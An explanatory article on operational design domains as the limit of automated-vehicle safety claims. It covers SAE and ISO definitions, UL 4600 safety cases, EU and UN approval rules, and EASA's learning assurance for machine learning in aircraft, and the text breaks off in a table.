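# Operational design domains as the boundary of a certification claim

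## What does a safety claim limited to an operational design domain say?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed an automated system, or one feature of it. The term comes from automated driving, where manufacturers use it to state on which roads, in what weather and at what speeds a vehicle can drive itself. Standards bodies and regulators limit their safety claims to the ODD because this lets them accept a system for stated conditions without determining how it would behave in all others. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, applies the same idea to machine learning in aircraft. It is much less clear whether anyone could apply it to a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks, because users choose most of those tasks after release and nobody fixes the conditions of use beforehand.

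Suppose a feature drives a car by itself on motorways, in dry daylight, at up to 60 km/h. Its maker applies for type approval, which is an authority's approval of a vehicle design before anyone may sell it, and the authority grants a certificate. The certification claim is the statement that this certificate supports. Here it would be roughly that the feature's risk of injuring someone is acceptably low under those conditions. A buyer can hold the maker to that claim, but an acceptably low risk still means that crashes can happen. The certificate gives no information about how the feature drives at night or in rain, and it does not cover the parking feature in the same car. The claim, as worded, also does not imply that the car will detect when rain begins.

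### The SAE definition and its six levels

Most standards take their definition of an ODD from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary and classification for driving automation maintained by the engineering society SAE International. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One of its examples is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather. Another is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

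J3016 defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving automation feature is designed to function, not necessarily to function safely. It imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance, so a maker can truthfully declare an ODD without any evidence that the feature is safe in it. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023), the international standard for specifying ODDs, includes safety in its definition, where the ODD represents the conditions within which a system can perform the driving task safely. A certification claim needs the ISO definition and some measure of what counts as safe.

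SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | Who drives | Who responds to a failure or an ODD exit | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver, while the system handles either steering or speed | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver | Limited |
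| 3, conditional | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | Unlimited |

From Level 3 upward, the hardware and software together count as an automated driving system (ADS). While active, an ADS performs the whole driving task: steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to traffic. It does not choose the destination. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its ODD. At Level 3, the ADS asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. At Level 4, it must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop on its own. The maker assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish it, because the level reflects what the designers intended.

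Levels 1 to 4 all have limited ODDs. Makers design Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their ODD and prevent operation outside it. With a Level 1 or 2 feature, the driver decides when to switch it on, so the ODD amounts to an instruction to the driver.

A higher level does not always mean a harder engineering problem. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on courses with barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather has to be far more capable. For this reason, SAE International requires both the level and the ODD to describe a feature accurately, and calls the pair a usage specification. Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many conditions it includes, so a car with four features has four ODDs.

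Level 5 has an "unlimited" ODD, which SAE International defines as the ADS being able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions, where a typically skilled human driver could reasonably operate a conventional vehicle. A Level 5 vehicle may therefore pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, or when a road is flooded or covered in glare ice, because those conditions would stop a person too. A vehicle that can drive every road in the United States but stays out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons still qualifies. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, remark that even experts may dispute the line between Levels 4 and 5, given that "unconditional" does not mean anywhere on earth. ISO describes Level 5 more loosely, as operation "everywhere". Under SAE International's definition, Level 5 is still limited by human driving ability,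 and nobody has specified that limit attribute by attribute.

These definitions come from the April 2021 revision of J3016, the latest that SAE International lists. ISO and SAE International jointly issued a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). ISO marked that edition for revision in June 2023. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned successor with the same title. Work on it began in August 2023. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues still called J3016 the prevalent taxonomy.

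### The claim as a conditional

Write D for the domain, c for the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, and r for the highest risk that the authority will accept, say one injury per million hours of driving. The claim then has this form:

*If c lies in D, risk is at most r.*

Only what happens inside D can make this claim false, and it gives no information about any c outside D. The excluded conditions may be dangerous, but their exclusion doesn't show that they are. SAE International notes that makers also draw ODDs for business reasons such as revenue potential and risk management. A feature proven at 60 km/h in the dry may well cope with 65 km/h in drizzle, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

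The public can easily miss that a safety claim holds only within the ODD. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. One of ISO's main reasons for standardising ODDs is to communicate these limits to users, a goal it calls "informed safety".

Because D is in the if-clause, shrinking it makes the claim easier to satisfy. A maker who removes every condition that caused trouble in testing ends up with a claim that is true but of little use. A buyer therefore learns very little from r alone. A rate of one injury per million hours is much harder to achieve on city streets in winter than on a fenced shuttle track.

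Relying on the claim on a real road requires four things. First, the description of D must be precise enough that two people would agree whether given conditions fall within it. Second, there must be evidence that risk inside D is at most r. Makers usually assemble this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Third, the system, or someone watching it, must detect when conditions leave D. Fourth, the response to leaving D must itself be safe.

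The description and the evidence establish the conditional. Detection and response concern the moments when its if-clause is false, and the claim can be perfectly true without them. A little arithmetic shows how much that matters. Let p be the share of driving time that the vehicle spends inside D, and let d be the share of the remaining time in which the system has detected the exit. Write I for the risk inside D, F for the risk during fallback and U for the risk while the system drives on unaware. The total risk is

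R = p × I + (1 − p) × [d × F + (1 − d) × U]

and the claim puts a limit on I alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that I is exactly 1 injury per million hours, that the car spends 99% of its time inside D, and that it detects its exits nine-tenths of the time. Let F be 10 and U be 1,000. Then R = 0.99 + 0.09 + 1.00 = 2.08 injuries per million hours. Nearly half of the injuries come from one hour in a thousand, and the certificate's statement about D stays true throughout.

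"Risk is at most r" can also mean either that the limit holds for every c in D or that it holds on average over D. Test driving measures an average, which depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the motorway feature causes 0.5 injuries per million hours in ordinary daylight and 10 when a low sun shines into its cameras. Both conditions are dry daylight, and both lie in D. If low sun makes up 5% of the test hours, the average is 0.975 and the feature passes. For commuters who spend 20% of their hours driving into the sun, the average is 2.4.

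In this example, the mix of conditions within D has changed, but no car has left D. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and those it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, also differs from an ODD exit. Such an input can occur well inside D, and a car can leave D without its cameras recording anything unlike the training data.

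### Writing the domain down

ISO provides a common list of attributes for describing D, divided into three groups. Scenery elements have a fixed location, such as roads, junctions, signs, lane markings and even a drawbridge, which opens and closes but stays in the same place. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

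Several of ISO's rules are meant to prevent vagueness. A broad attribute includes everything under it, so a maker that lists rain has included cloudbursts. If the system can handle only light rain, the maker has to list rain below 2.5 mm an hour instead. Every attribute needs an objective measure. Attributes may depend on one another, as with a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, and a boundary may include time, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. ISO calls for tests inside the boundary, across it and outside it, where the system should not start. But the standard does not cover the basic test procedures for the attributes or the requirements for monitoring them. It provides the first of the four things a claim needs and leaves most of the other three to other documents.

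The grouping draws on PAS 1883, the British Standards Institution's (BSI) specification for ODDs. ISO's standard uses the PAS 1883 taxonomy and adds a format for writing definitions with it, according to *OpenODD*, a concept paper from ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in its vocabulary of automated driving, repeats SAE International's definition and refers readers to PAS 1883.

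According to ASAM, neither standard gives a format that simulation software can process. Its paper proposes a language with an exact syntax that people can still read. A program can then check whether a test scenario or a recorded drive falls inside D, and list the scenarios that a new version of D adds or drops. It can also measure how often a vehicle meets a given attribute value. The low-sun example depends on this quantity, which is called exposure.

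Chinese standards set a wider boundary than the ODD. The ODD mainly describes the vehicle's surroundings, but *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* argues that the vehicle's internal state also determines whether the system can operate safely. The paper proposes a broader term, the operational design condition (ODC). China's national standard GB/T 45312-2025, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025), sets general requirements and a basic set of elements for ODCs, which include the ODD and the state of the vehicle and its occupants. ISO covers the same extension in an annex, for information only.

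A sleeping driver shows the difference between an ODD and an ODC. SAE International still considers a person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is active to be the fallback-ready user, though one who is failing in that role, and the ODD is unaffected. Under an ODC, the maker can include "driver awake" as a condition, so the car is outside its ODC once the driver falls asleep. This makes the claim's conditions stricter and gives the system more to detect. *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), another Chinese standard, therefore requires an ADS to identify continuously whether its ODC holds.

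A shared list of elements has not yet made declarations comparable. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, a public registry that follows GB/T 45312-2025, says it was built partly because each car maker declares its conditions in its own format, so regulators and outside laboratories cannot compare the declarations directly.

### Designed conditions and actual conditions

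The motorway feature's D might consist of six attributes, two from each of ISO's groups. The last three columns of the table give the conditions one car meets in an afternoon.

| Attribute | Group | Designed domain | 15:00 | 15:20 | 15:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Scenery | Motorway | Motorway | Motorway | Motorway |
| Lane markings | Scenery | Visible, with gaps of at most 5 seconds | Visible | Visible | Visible |
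| Rainfall | Environment | 0 mm/h | 0 mm/h | 1.5 mm/h | 0 mm/h |
| Light | Environment | Between sunrise and sunset | Day | Day | Day |
| Pedestrians | Dynamic | None on the carriageway | None | None | None |
| Own speed | Dynamic | At most 60 km/h | 55 km/h | 55 km/h | 55 km/h |
| Inside D? | | | Yes | No | Yes |

The designed domain belongs to the feature and stays the same when the weather turns. ASAM names the confusion of the ODD with the real world as a specific misuse of the term in practice. ISO has separate words for the two sides. The conditions around the vehicle right now, which change from one time column to the next, are its current operational domain. The conditions to expect wherever someone plans to use the vehicle are the target operational domain. A motorway in a rainy county has showers in its target domain, and this feature's D excludes them, so the target domain reaches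 beyond D. ISO then calls for measures to reduce the risk. (Both bodies also use plain "operational domain" for real-world conditions. EASA gives that phrase another sense: the conditions in which a whole AI-based system operates, as distinct from the ODD of the machine-learning part inside it.)

The relation between the two sides has a simple mathematical form, which Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, works out. Each attribute takes a value at every time and place. A statement compares one attribute with a limit, for example "rainfall = 0", and is either true or false at that time and place. The ODD specification is a finite list of such statements, S1 to S6 in the table. The ODD itself is the part of the real-world domain that the list picks out, and it may contain infinitely many situations:

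D = {c : S1, S2, S3, S4, S5 and S6 are all true of c}

The "and" matters. At 15:20 five of the six statements are true, and the car is outside D all the same.

Formal notation also makes it easier to spot mistakes that are hard to see in prose. Shakeri criticizes SAE International because J3016 never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", which leaves engineering teams free to read them differently. Even his own three-line example is inconsistent. Its wording allows speeds up to 60 km/h, but its formula requires a speed below 60, so only the wording puts a car travelling at exactly 60 inside D.

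An ODD exit occurs when the shower begins. Under SAE International's approach, a brief change, such as a short stretch of obscured lane lines, need not count as an exit, because the ADS determines when a change calls for fallback. But if the system also determines what counts as an exit, rain will never count for a system that cannot sense it. A safety claim needs a stricter convention, in which an exit occurs when actual conditions stop meeting D, whether or not the system detects the change. Any tolerance must then be written into D, where a regulator can read it, like the five-second gap for lane markings in the table.

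At 15:40 the rain has stopped and all six statements are true again, but the road is still wet. The maker meant to require a dry road but specified rainfall instead. The car is therefore back inside D, the claim applies, and a skid on standing water counts against r. ISO's taxonomy has entries for the road surface, so a more careful author would have excluded wet roads. A restrictive specification would also have put the wet road outside D, because it excludes every attribute value its author does not include, whereas a permissive specification includes every value its author does not exclude.

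Neither default helps with things missing from the taxonomy. ASAM, following a comment in PAS 1883, accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. It asks only that an ODD be complete relative to the chosen list, with every attribute on it assigned to the inside or the outside. A lorry carrying a load of traffic lights down the motorway is unlikely to be on any such list. All six statements still hold when the lorry passes, so the claim covers the encounter, whether or not the maker tested for it.

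## How do UL 4600 and vehicle regulators tie approval to the domain?

UL 4600 is a safety standard that requires developers to address encounters like the lorry full of traffic lights on paper before a vehicle meets one on the road. It is published by Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit standards body. The third and current edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, came out on 17 March 2023. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and gives criteria for judging their safety cases. Vehicle regulators in the European Union and at the United Nations have since written the same combination of an ODD and a safety case into law.

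### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement about the vehicle, for example that it stops before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough to believe the claim. Most claims are too broad to support directly, so the developer splits them into narrower ones until each has evidence an assessor can look up.

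To stop developers from overlooking hazards, the standard provides long lists of topics that it calls prompt elements. They include misleading sensor data, biased training data, inaccurate simulation models, mistakes by maintenance staff, and changes in the surroundings over the vehicle's life. The developer must consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. UL (2023) describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects teams to add any topics their vehicle and ODD require. A team whose route passes a depot for roadworks equipment should add lorries carrying traffic lights, but it may not think of them.

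The safety case also has to state the ODD, and by default the standard doesn't assume lanes, markings or any other structure. One of UL's examples is a car sent into a farm field used for overflow parking, with no markings or attendants, and with cows and hay bales scattered about. In another, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire. Hoses and debris cover the road, the traffic signals have lost power, and injured people are calling driverless taxis to take them to urgent care. A developer whose vehicle needs a structured environment must explicitly exclude such settings. Otherwise, as under ISO's permissive specification, the developer's safety argument has to cover them.

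UL 4600 accepts that developers will often draw the ODD to exclude conditions in which the vehicle won't provide full service, such as a burning street. They must then argue that the exclusion doesn't itself cause unacceptable risk. If the ODD excludes unpaved roads, the developer might argue that its maps keep the vehicle off them, but the argument must also cover a paved road that a repaving crew has stripped of its markings while traffic still uses it. If the ODD excludes snow, the safety case must cover unforecast snow that starts during a trip.

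The conditional claim limits only the risk inside D. A UL 4600 safety case also needs arguments about how often the vehicle leaves D, whether it detects that it has left, and how dangerous its fallback is.

### A short argument, from the claim down to the evidence

Suppose a company runs 20 driverless shuttles on a mapped route through a town, at up to 40 km/h, with snow excluded from the ODD. It wants to show that the service causes at most one injury per million operating hours. Part of its safety case might look like this invented example.

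| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The service causes at most 1 injury per million hours | The claims below cover driving inside the ODD and every way of leaving it | The rows below |
| Risk inside the ODD is low enough | The team has identified the hazards on the route, and the shuttle controls each of them | Hazard analysis, with test results for each hazard |
| The shuttle does not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a stopped bus | It slows to 15 km/h beside buses, and from that speed it can stop in about 3 metres | Track tests with a moving dummy; brake measurements; driving logs |
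| No trip starts in snow | The dispatcher cancels trips when the forecast includes snow | Written procedure; records of cancelled trips |
| Snow that starts during a trip adds little risk | The shuttle detects the snow and stops in its lane, and this happens rarely | Detection tests in snow; the town's weather records; injury estimates for a stopped shuttle |

The pedestrian row is the easiest to check, because an assessor can repeat the test. The row above it is the weakest, since no test can show that the team has found all the hazards.

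The last row follows UL's own snow example, and its result depends on how often unforecast snow falls. If each shuttle runs for 3,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 60,000 hours, and the target allows 0.06 injuries a year. If each shuttle meets unforecast snow twice a year, the fleet makes 40 emergency stops. At a 1-in-10,000 chance of an injury per stop, these add 0.004 injuries a year, or about 7% of the allowance. In a mountain town with 30 such snowfalls a year, the same shuttles would make 600 stops, which alone would use up the entire allowance.

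The shuttles and the ODD are identical in the two towns, but the weather falls outside the ODD more often in one than in the other. An argument for excluding snow therefore holds only for places where snow is rare. In UL's example, the developer needs evidence that snow will be infrequent enough "in the deployment location".

### What an assessor checks

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes the assessment. A principal contributor to the standard last updated the document in September 2021, before the current edition of the standard. Experts on the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company according to the document, then mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, meaning that each claim leads to evidence that exists. The resulting report states how far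 the developer has met the standard's requirements. The developer doesn't have to show the safety case to the public or to any third party.

An outsider who reads that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 therefore learns that an argument exists and that someone independent has audited it. Conformity does not certify that the vehicle is safe. UL considers its requirements necessary "but possibly not sufficient", and it leaves others to decide how much risk society should accept. In terms of the conditional, the standard requires a developer to argue for r but does not set its value.

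UL 4600 also doesn't cover whether human supervision works. If a vehicle is supposed to give the driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control and gives only five, that is a defect under the standard, but the standard doesn't address whether ten seconds is enough. The developer of a Level 3 feature, which relies on a person as its fallback, has to find evidence elsewhere that the person can take over in time.

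A developer can count toward the safety case work done under other standards, such as ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, is mostly about how to design, verify and validate Level 3 and 4 systems, while UL 4600 is about how to judge the resulting safety argument, so a company can use both. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe how to structure that argument. The University of York's SACE guidance (2022) offers a template that makes operation outside the intended context a separate stage of the safety case.

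### European type approval

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for type approval of the ADS in driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a predefined route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. Cars with a Level 3 lane-keeping system come under UN Regulation No. 157 instead.

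The manufacturer declares the ODD, which covers the top speed, the type of road, the countries or areas, and the weather. It has wide discretion but must justify its choice to the approval authority, according to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The ADS must recognise the conditions that define its ODD. The regulation lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, the category of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude rain from a vehicle's ODD if the vehicle cannot detect rain.

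The vehicle must anticipate leaving its ODD where it can. When it reaches the boundary, it must carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. Braking should normally not exceed 4 m/s², a rate that stops a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h in a little over 15 metres. The ADS also warns the operator, if there is one, and the vehicle may move off again only after its self-checks or the operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

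In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added a rule for self-parking cars that only appear to leave their ODD. If a car's positioning system briefly places it outside the car park, the car may continue its trip once it has confirmed that it is inside. It is more dangerous when a car has left its ODD but its system still places it inside. The 2022 regulation covers this error under the general duty to detect exits, and it requires authorities to check critical scenarios, such as the vehicle reaching its ODD boundary.

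### Who tests, and against what

The manufacturer does most of the testing. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, reviews the documents, spot-checks the safety argument and chooses combinations of test parameters. It must also conduct or witness some physical tests, and it cannot base an approval on simulation alone. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the authority decides how much to test beyond the minimum. If an ODD covers several member states, the manufacturer must supply evidence that the vehicle obeys the traffic rules in each of them, but the authority doesn't have to drive the vehicle in every one.

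The ODD determines which tests apply. If a scenario on the regulation's list lies outside the ODD, the authority disregards it, so a town shuttle never has to show that it can join a motorway. For the scenarios that remain, the regulation supplies performance requirements that don't depend on how narrow the ODD is. One of them concerns another vehicle cutting in. The ADS must avoid a collision if, at that moment, the time left before impact is at least

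T = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, β the strongest braking available, ρ the time the ADS needs to start braking and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. The regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds for a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, T is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, gentler braking raises T to 3.63 seconds.

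These values apply in all weather, so a manufacturer that includes rain in its ODD has to meet the same 1.64 seconds on a wet road. This is a reason to leave rain out. Manufacturers may depart from the regulation's parameters only if they document their own assumptions and show that these leave no unreasonable risk.

Here, a risk is "unreasonable" if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The manufacturer must show that the risk is not unreasonable, both for the service overall and for each safety-relevant scenario. The European Commission suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible overall target, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

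The scenario requirement partly closes the gap between an average over D and a limit that holds everywhere in D. The regulation lists low sunlight glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario, so a vehicle that drives badly into a low sun could fail despite a good average. But the requirement covers only scenarios that somebody has identified. For conditions inside the ODD that nobody has tested, the manufacturer must convince the authority by other means that the vehicle stays under safe control.

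### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. It adopted two texts because countries certify vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

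UNECE's *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the text that went to the vote, requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of company processes for finding and handling hazards over the vehicle's whole life. The manufacturer must validate the ADS in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case that the ADS can safely perform the entire driving task. It must then monitor its vehicles in service and report on them. The UN Regulation has the same basic requirements, with an audit of the safety management system.

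In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). A briefing from the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also notes that the draft GTR does not set a single performance metric. The EU regulation, with its 1.64 seconds, is closer to older vehicle rules. Because the UN rules have fewer fixed tests, an authority applying them depends more on the quality of the safety case, including how precisely it describes the ODD.

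UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless enough of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

### Moving an approved vehicle to a new area

A company that wants to run its approved shuttle in a second town may need a new approval, depending on whether the ODD specifies the first town itself or only the conditions found there.

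In the EU, the ODD includes the specific locations where the vehicle will operate. Ciuffo and colleagues read the regulation as requiring evidence for those locations, so a manufacturer that adds one must have its type approval amended, possibly after further tests. Once the approval covers a location, nobody should need to test the vehicle's driving ability there again. Local authorities may still ask the operator to show that the transport service as a whole is safe, provided they don't duplicate the regulation's requirements. A report for Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish Transport Agency, concludes that countries also need their own rules on traffic, liability and use before such vehicles can operate in practice.

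The draft guidance on the UN rules is more permissive. An August 2026 proposal would remove the square brackets that marked its paragraph on new areas as unsettled. According to the summary in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a new area may fall within the existing ODD, and deployment there might then require no change to the ODD if the manufacturer has considered the area's conditions and environment. The manufacturer must amend its safety case if traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the ADS has shown it can comply with. The guidance as a whole was due before UNECE's working party on automated vehicles in September 2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

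A shuttle moved from one German town to a similar one could keep the same ODD. If it moved to Britain, where traffic keeps left, its safety case would have to change even if the roads and weather matched. Differences in driver behaviour are harder to judge. Drivers in one city may routinely block junctions or ignore pedestrian crossings, and a manufacturer may not learn this before its vehicles arrive.

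The argument for excluding snow fails in the mountain town, yet the draft guidance could be read as requiring no amendment there, because the traffic laws are the same and the streets fit the shuttle's ODD on every snow-free day. Only the proviso about considering local conditions would lead manufacturers to address the problem, and only if they understand "conditions" to include those outside the ODD.

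### Self-certification and California

The United States does not require this kind of approval before sale. A manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces them afterwards through compliance tests and defect investigations. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), the federal standards don't explicitly address fully driverless vehicles, and each state decides whether to permit testing and deployment.

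California used this power to tie permission to the ODD. Under the deployment rules that took effect in 2018, a manufacturer had to disclose the ODD in its permit application and certify that it had designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving autonomously outside the disclosed areas. It also had to identify common conditions, such as snow, fog and wet roads, in which the vehicle could not drive reliably, or explain how the vehicle would safely disengage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles began a broad revision of these rules in April 2025.

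The certified statement is about containment, which the EU regulation treats as one performance requirement among many. It is easier to disprove than a claim about risk, because a single autonomous trip outside the disclosed area is evidence against it, while a single crash inside the ODD doesn't show that the crash rate is too high.

### Does approval settle the uncertainty or move it onto the road?

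European approval may settle less than it appears to, although it looks much stricter than self-certification. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) identifies three changes that the EU regulation makes to vehicle approval. First, ODDs limit the scope of automated driving. Second, scenario tests assess the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its components. Third, road testing and monitoring after sale remove the boundary between testing a vehicle and deploying it. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about how these systems behave. The public become subjects of an experiment in which regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after vehicles reach the market.

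Under the regulation, an authority that grants approval treats the remaining risk as acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service, based on documents, audits and tests. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime and must have processes for dealing with safety gaps that emerge after registration. If a manufacturer substitutes its own scenario parameters for the regulation's, data from vehicles in service must support its assumptions, so some of the evidence for the approval cannot exist until after the authority has granted it.

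Manufacturers of ordinary cars also have duties after approval. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) notes that an authority must be satisfied with the arrangements for ensuring that later vehicles match the approved type. In-service reporting on an ADS, by contrast, can show that the approved design itself was less safe than everyone thought, which is closer to what Eriksson means by an experiment.

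The claim that the public are test subjects needs some qualification, because the regulation requires a good deal of evidence before the first sale. The manufacturer needs validation results for the whole ODD and for each safety-relevant scenario, physical tests that the authority runs or watches, and a certificate for its safety management system. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* places the evidentiary risk mainly before market entry under type approval, in test records and approval dossiers, and mainly after market entry under self-certification. On that comparison, Eriksson's description fits the American system better than the European one.

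The European Commission's recitals cite the complexity of the technology as the reason for supplementing performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's own documentation, and they also provide for reports from vehicles in use. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) stressed that vehicles enter the EU market only after certification, whereas other jurisdictions rely on self-certification. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UNECE rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) treats them as the start of an evolving framework, not as a definitive validation of the technology.

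Eriksson is right that approval leaves the uncertainty open, but no approval could remove it at the level of safety in question. The Commission's suggested target is one death per ten million hours, and a manufacturer would need an enormous amount of driving to check a design against it by counting deaths. It matters more how many people are exposed while the evidence accumulates. Until recently, narrow ODDs and a cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type kept that number down. If 1,500 vehicles each drive 3,000 hours in a year, they drive 4.5 million hours in total, and a design that exactly meets the target would cause about 0.45 deaths on average. A year without a death would therefore be weak evidence that the design is safe enough.

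The Commission's amendment of March 2026 makes it possible to lift the cap for self-parking cars, which may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in their path. At such speeds, a mistake by the approval authority would probably do limited harm. A similar change for vehicles that drive through cities would expose far more people to the same uncertainty, making Eriksson's objection much stronger.

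## How does EASA's learning assurance tie a trained model to its domain?

Vehicle regulators mostly judge the finished vehicle, while aviation authorities also examine how a company developed the onboard software. Machine learning disrupts that examination.

Engineers who write conventional aircraft software follow a process called development assurance, usually under the DO-178 standard. They write requirements for the whole system, divide these into requirements for each program, write code to satisfy them and test the code against them. An inspector can then pick any line of code and find the requirement it implements.

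A company can require a camera system to find runways, but it can't write rules for what a runway looks like in every light. Instead, it collects labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until a neural network marks the runways correctly. No inspector can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and the network may do well on every training image but fail on the next one it receives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 and related standards to this shift from requirements to data.

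Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on artificial intelligence (2024) keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole and adds learning assurance for the parts that learn from data. EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained part must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, be sufficiently robust, and generalise, meaning that it performs adequately on data that was not in its training set. Nobody can test a network on every possible unseen image, so the developer has to state which conditions those images may come from, and EASA uses the ODD for this.

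The Concept Paper isn't binding law, but EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under a person's full oversight (Level 2). The developer must freeze the model by the time of approval, which rules out a network that keeps learning in flight.

EASA also limits how safety-critical a model may be. Airborne software and hardware are graded from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. For now, EASA will not accept level A or B for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Narrowing the ODD therefore cannot make a network eligible if its errors could still contribute to a catastrophe.

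### One domain for the system and another for the model

In a car, the ODD applies to a whole driving feature. EASA uses two domains, the first of which is the operational domain (OD), the set of conditions for which engineers designed the whole AI-based system. The second, the ODD, applies to what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, meaning the trained model and the items that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA's OD serves roughly the same purpose as the automotive ODD, and that EASA's ODD is a different concept.

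The two domains need different levels of detail. Pilots and airlines describe conditions in terms such as visibility and distance from the runway. A network receives only pixels, so its developers need a finer description to decide which images to collect.

A hypothetical system helps the pilot of a small aircraft line up with a runway. A camera takes pictures of the view ahead, and a network marks the runway's corners in each one. Ordinary software then works out the aircraft's position, and a display shows whether the pilot should fly higher, lower, left or right. The pilot makes every decision, so this is a Level 1 system.

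The developer begins with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and how. Under objective CO-04 of the EASA paper, the developer must document this concept with a focus on the operational domain (OD) and any operational limitations. It should include scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected. For a system used during landing, the developer would describe an ordinary approach in daylight and one in which the display goes blank 1 km from the runway.

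Under CO-06, the developer then breaks the system down into functions and allocates each one, assigning the network the task of finding the corners. Objective DA-03 connects the two domains by requiring the developer to define the parameters of the ODD and "trace them to the corresponding parameters pertaining to the OD when applicable". The runway system's parameters might look like this.

| OD of the landing system | ODD of the network and its processing | Images the developer needs |
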